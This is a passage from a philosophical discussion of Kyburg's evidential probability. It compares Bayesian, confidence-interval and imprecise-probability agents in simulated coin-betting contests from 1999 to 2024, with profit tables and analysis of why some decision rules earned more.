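A Bayesian can object that this theory stops giving advice just when a person needs it. Someone who has to act may do better with a definite credence, even one based on little evidence, and this can be tested.

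### The 1999 contest

Kyburg and Teng (2013) ran such a test in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, a conference paper from 1999. They thought that arguments about the meaning of probability had relied too much on conflicting intuitions. Since one outcome can't refute a probability and sensible methods agree in the long run, they looked for differences in short runs. Using an idea from Murtezaoğlu's 1998 dissertation, they had agents who follow different methods bet on the same kind of event.

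The event is the toss of a coin of unknown bias. Before each toss, the program draws a price at random between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Each agent may buy a ticket at that price, sell one or decline. The agents bet against the program and not against each other, and they learn from every toss whether or not they bet on it. Three agents took part:

- The Bayesian usually starts from a flat prior. After h heads in k tosses, its probability of heads is (h + 1)/(k + 2). It buys if the price is no higher than this and otherwise sells.
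- The confidence agent computes a confidence interval for the bias. It buys if the price is below the interval, sells if the price is above it, and declines if the price is inside. Before the first toss its interval is [0, 1].
- The sample agent treats the observed frequency of heads as the probability.

The Bayesian always has a reason to bet, but the confidence agent declines nearly everything at first. Kyburg and Teng were unsure how to make the contest fair, and decided to limit each agent to a fixed number of bets. The Bayesian and the sample agent use theirs on the last tosses of the run, when they know most about the coin, and accept whatever prices come up. The confidence agent bets whenever a price falls outside its interval, until it has no bets left. No agent may return to a toss it has declined.

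The biases were .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9, and the runs were 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 tosses long. The agents could bet on between 10% and 100% of the tosses. Confidence levels ranged from 50% to 99%, and each combination of settings had 100 runs. The next table gives the profit in dollars, averaged over all five biases, with a 90% confidence level, a flat prior and bets on half the tosses.

| Tosses | Sample agent | Bayesian | Confidence agent |
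|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .208 | .292 | .067 |
| 5 | .284 | .304 | .186 |
| 10 | .304 | .315 | .289 |
| 20 | .320 | .319 | .393 |
| 30 | .318 | .318 | .434 |
| 50 | .329 | .330 | .444 |

These are profits per bet allowed, so a bet the confidence agent did not make counts as zero profit. Its profit per bet placed was higher still.

The confidence agent did best at modest confidence levels. With 20 tosses and ten bets, it earned .413 at the 70% level, .393 at 90% and .321 at 99%. The last figure is about what the Bayesian earned. The Bayesian's profit depended on its prior, falling from .319 to .264 with a prior equivalent to having already seen ten heads, and to .282 with one equivalent to ten tails.

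Kyburg and Teng took the flat prior's success as support for the principle of indifference, which seems to read too much into the result. A prior equivalent to having already seen ten heads and ten tails earned slightly more than the flat one at biases of .3, .5 and .7. It lost overall only because it did much worse at .1 and .9, and coins with these extreme biases made up two fifths of the test. If most of the coins had been nearly fair, the second prior would have won, and a record of how often such coins turn up would have been a good reason to use it, even by Kyburg's standards.

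They concluded mainly that accepting and rejecting hypotheses about frequencies has practical advantages over conditionalizing on a prior. They inferred that acceptance is more than a shorthand for Bayesian updating.

### Where the extra profit came from

Suppose an agent knows that the coin's bias is p. At a price t it gains the distance between p and t on average, by buying when t is below p and selling when t is above. If it has to bet at every price, its expected profit is

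(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2,

which is .25 for a fair coin, .29 for a bias of .3 or .7, and .41 for a bias of .1 or .9. The average over the five biases is .33.

The Bayesian's profit had already reached .330 with 50 tosses. No better way of estimating the bias could have raised it further, as long as the Bayesian bet on the last tosses at whatever prices came up. The confidence agent's profit of .444 must therefore have come from its choice of bets.

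The same calculation shows why sensible estimates all do nearly as well as one another. An agent that bets at every price and uses an estimate e instead of p earns

(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2 − (e − p)².

The penalty is the squared error, as in the Brier score. For a fair coin, a flat prior gives an average squared error of only about .017 after ten tosses.

Now take an agent that declines every price inside an interval [L, U]. Its expected profit per toss is

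(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2 − ((L − p)² + (U − p)²) / 2.

After 10 heads in 20 tosses, the 90% interval is about [.3, .7]. If the coin is fair, the agent earns .25 − .04 = .21 per toss. It bets on only 60% of the tosses, so it earns .35 per bet. Declining a price near the bias gives up only a small gain. This helps the agent only when bets are scarce, because it can then save the bet for a better price.

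The results fit this explanation. The last column of the next table gives the long-run profit of an agent that knows the bias and bets on the same share of tosses, choosing only those with the most favorable prices. The other figures come from runs of 20 tosses.

| Bets allowed in 20 tosses | Bayesian | Confidence agent | Knows the bias, picks the best prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .312 | .534 | .695 |
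| 6 | .325 | .480 | .605 |
| 10 | .319 | .393 | .517 |
| 14 | .314 | .296 | .438 |
| 20 | .304 | .207 | .330 |

The confidence agent did better as bets became scarcer. When the agents could bet on every toss, being selective had no value and the Bayesian won, .304 to .207.

A Bayesian agent could wait for good prices by betting only when the price is at least .25 away from its probability of heads, until it has only as many tosses left as bets, and then betting on every toss. By a rough calculation, its average profit with 20 tosses and ten bets would be about .44, which is more than the confidence agent earned at any level. A Bayesian could also imitate the confidence agent directly, by declining prices inside the range where it is 90% sure the bias lies. After 10 heads in 20 tosses that range is about [.33, .67], so the two agents would make nearly the same bets.

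The confidence agent's advantage would also disappear in very long runs. Its interval would shrink until the agent declined hardly any prices. It would then use up its bets in the first half of the run and earn about .33 per bet, while a Bayesian that waited would still earn about .52.

The rule of waiting for a gap of .25 requires the Bayesian to know how the program draws the prices. If they always fell close to the bias, the Bayesian would wait in vain until the end of the run. The confidence agent needs no such knowledge, because its interval gives it a reason to decline some bets whatever prices come later. That is convenient, but it falls well short of showing that accepting intervals gives better guidance than conditionalizing. Kyburg and Teng were aware of the problem and said that further work should consider a "more finely articulated Bayesian strategy".

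### Simulations without a limit on bets

Two decades later, in *A Battle in the Statistics Wars* (2021), Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis returned to the contest, whose result the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield had described as a puzzle. They used the same five biases. In each game the agents watched nine tosses and could bet on the tenth, or watched four and could bet on the fifth. The agents remembered earlier games. For each setting, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 games each and gave every agent the same tosses and prices.

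They also added an agent that follows Jon Williamson's rule and picks the value closest to .5 in a confidence interval. The table below gives average profits over the first ten games, in the version with ten tosses per game.

| Agent | Bias .1 | Bias .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, flat prior | .406 | .253 |
| Bayesian, prior strongly favoring heads | .024 | .134 |
| Confidence agent, 50% level | .404 | .244 |
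| Confidence agent, 99% level | .372 | .209 |
| Williamson's method, 50% level | .401 | .255 |
| Williamson's method, 99% level | .359 | .258 |
| An agent that knows the bias (expected) | .410 | .250 |

The flat-prior Bayesian and the confidence agent at the 50% level performed almost equally well. The prior that strongly favored heads acted like 99 heads already seen, and it reduced the agent's profit for a long time. At a bias of .1, the agent with this prior still averaged a profit of only .341 over the first 100 games, although it had seen nearly 1,000 tosses by the end of them.

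Radzvilas and colleagues suggested that random error could explain the confidence agent's lead in the 1999 study, since Kyburg and Teng ran only 100 simulations per setting. This is hard to believe, because at 50 tosses the lead was .114, while each agent's average over 12,500 allowed bets had a standard error of about .004.

A better explanation is that the new contest had no limit on bets. An agent could bet in every game, as in the last row of the 1999 table, where the confidence agent lost. The new confidence agent also chose at random among buying, selling and declining when the price was inside its interval. On average this earned the same as declining, because the expected gain from buying equals the expected loss from selling. The agent therefore had no way to profit from being selective.

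The gap was small this time because the agents had seen at least nine tosses before their first bet and the intervals soon narrowed. With a fair coin, the price fell inside the 50% interval in only about 14 of the 1,000 games and inside the 99% interval in about 51.

Kyburg and Teng had proposed charging the confidence agent for declining, to make it bet more often. Radzvilas and colleagues tried this with several charges, including one so high that the agent always bet. Its performance relative to the sample agent did not change systematically. One would expect this if the agent only switches from choosing randomly among buying, selling and declining to choosing randomly between buying and selling, which also gains nothing on average.

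### Which decision rule suits an interval

The choice of decision rule makes more difference. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) gave agents Kyburg's intervals and a range of decision rules, including the kinds he had mentioned, and again compared them with a flat-prior Bayesian. In each game, every agent watched four tosses and could then bet on the fifth. Each setting had 1,000 tests of 1,000 games.

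In this game the rules differ mainly in the prices they decline:

- Maximin, the minimax rule described above, declines every price inside the interval. This is how the confidence agent bet in 1999.
- A rule of the economist Leonid Hurwicz weighs an act's worst expectation against its best. With three quarters of the weight on the worst, it declines prices in the middle half of the interval.
- Minimax regret declines prices in the middle third.
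- Hurwicz's rule with half the weight or less on the worst expectation declines nothing. It buys if the price is below the middle of the interval and sells if it is above.

The agents that declined nothing did best, and at the 50% confidence level they matched the Bayesian at every bias. Minimax regret earned about as much, since the bets it declined were worth little. For a fair coin and the interval [.3, .7], declining bets priced in the middle third of the interval costs less than half a cent per toss, while declining all bets priced in the interval costs 4 cents. Maximin and an agent that chose at random among undominated acts earned least. So the rule that won the 1999 contest was among the worst once the agents could bet as often as they liked.

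Levi's rule also appears among the leaders, but the program may not have applied the rule as the paper defines it. The defined rule permits both buying and selling whenever the price is strictly inside the interval, and the agent is supposed to choose at random among permitted acts. Such an agent should have earned no more than the one that used interval dominance. But the results for Levi's rule are identical to those for Hurwicz's rule with a weight of a half or less, so the agent in the program seems to have followed something like Hurwicz's rule.

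An agent that decides by the midpoint of its interval is effectively using a single probability. After three heads in four tosses, the 50% interval is about [.46, .93]. Its midpoint is .69, close to the .67 that a flat prior gives, so it is not surprising that the two methods earn the same. The 99% interval is about [.11, 1.00] and its midpoint is only .55, so an agent using it learns more slowly. This is why the agent matched the Bayesian at every bias only at the 50% level.

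That finding fits badly with Kyburg's account of acceptance, which ties the level to the most unequal stakes a person expects to face. A ticket priced at 1 cent offers stakes of 99 to 1, so his account would suggest a level of about .99 for this game. Radzvilas and colleagues point out that Kyburg let the level vary with the context, and that a 50% interval is at least more likely than not to include the bias. But his rule would not lead to a level of 50%. A low level does well in this game because a slightly wrong estimate costs only its squared error, while a wide interval makes the agent pass up good bets or learn slowly.

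This would change if somebody who knew the bias set the prices. Such an opponent could pick a price between the true bias and the estimate of an agent that always bets, and the agent would lose money on average on every such bet. An agent that declines prices inside its interval can lose on average only if the interval misses the bias, which at the 90% level happens at most one time in ten. Maximin and a high level of acceptance therefore suit a market with better-informed traders. None of these simulations includes such a trader, so they measure the profit that caution gives up but not the losses to better-informed traders that it prevents.

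### Sets of priors in the same game

Some Bayesians, like Levi, use a set of probability functions instead of one. In the betting game, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*) found that the wider an agent's set of starting probabilities, the more slowly it learned and the less it earned compared with a flat-prior Bayesian. No decision rule removed the problem. They call this the ambiguity dilemma, since a wide set represents ignorance well but leads to worse decisions. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an account of the work from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, adds that the problem goes well beyond inertia, the extreme case in which evidence never changes the agent's range of probabilities.

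In their 2024 paper, Radzvilas and colleagues asked whether a different way of updating would help. Dempster–Shafer theory, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, gives each statement a degree of support and a degree of plausibility, which work much like a lower and an upper probability. Its rule for combining evidence always gives a range at least as narrow as conditionalizing the whole set does. Kyburg had thought this a fault, because the rule "exaggerates the impact of evidence". Narrower ranges might have helped an agent that learns too slowly, but Radzvilas and colleagues found that the rule does not avoid the dilemma.

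Kyburg's own method avoids the dilemma because it needs no priors. Suppose an agent's set of priors includes one that acts like 99 heads already seen and another that acts like 99 tails. After one head in ten tosses, the agent's probability of heads ranges from about .02 to .91. The 90% confidence interval from the same tosses is about [.01, .39]. This comparison supports what Kyburg said about learning from ignorance better than the 1999 profits do.

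All of these contests leave out the most distinctive part of Kyburg's theory. Every toss belongs to one obvious reference class, so no agent has to choose between a well-known broad class and a poorly known narrow one. A contest about the ten patients with a rare gene would test the strength rule, but the differences might be hard to detect. If the best estimate after seven cures is .80 and Kyburg's rules give .90, an agent that follows the rules and bets at random prices loses an average of .10² dollars, or one cent, on each $1 ticket.
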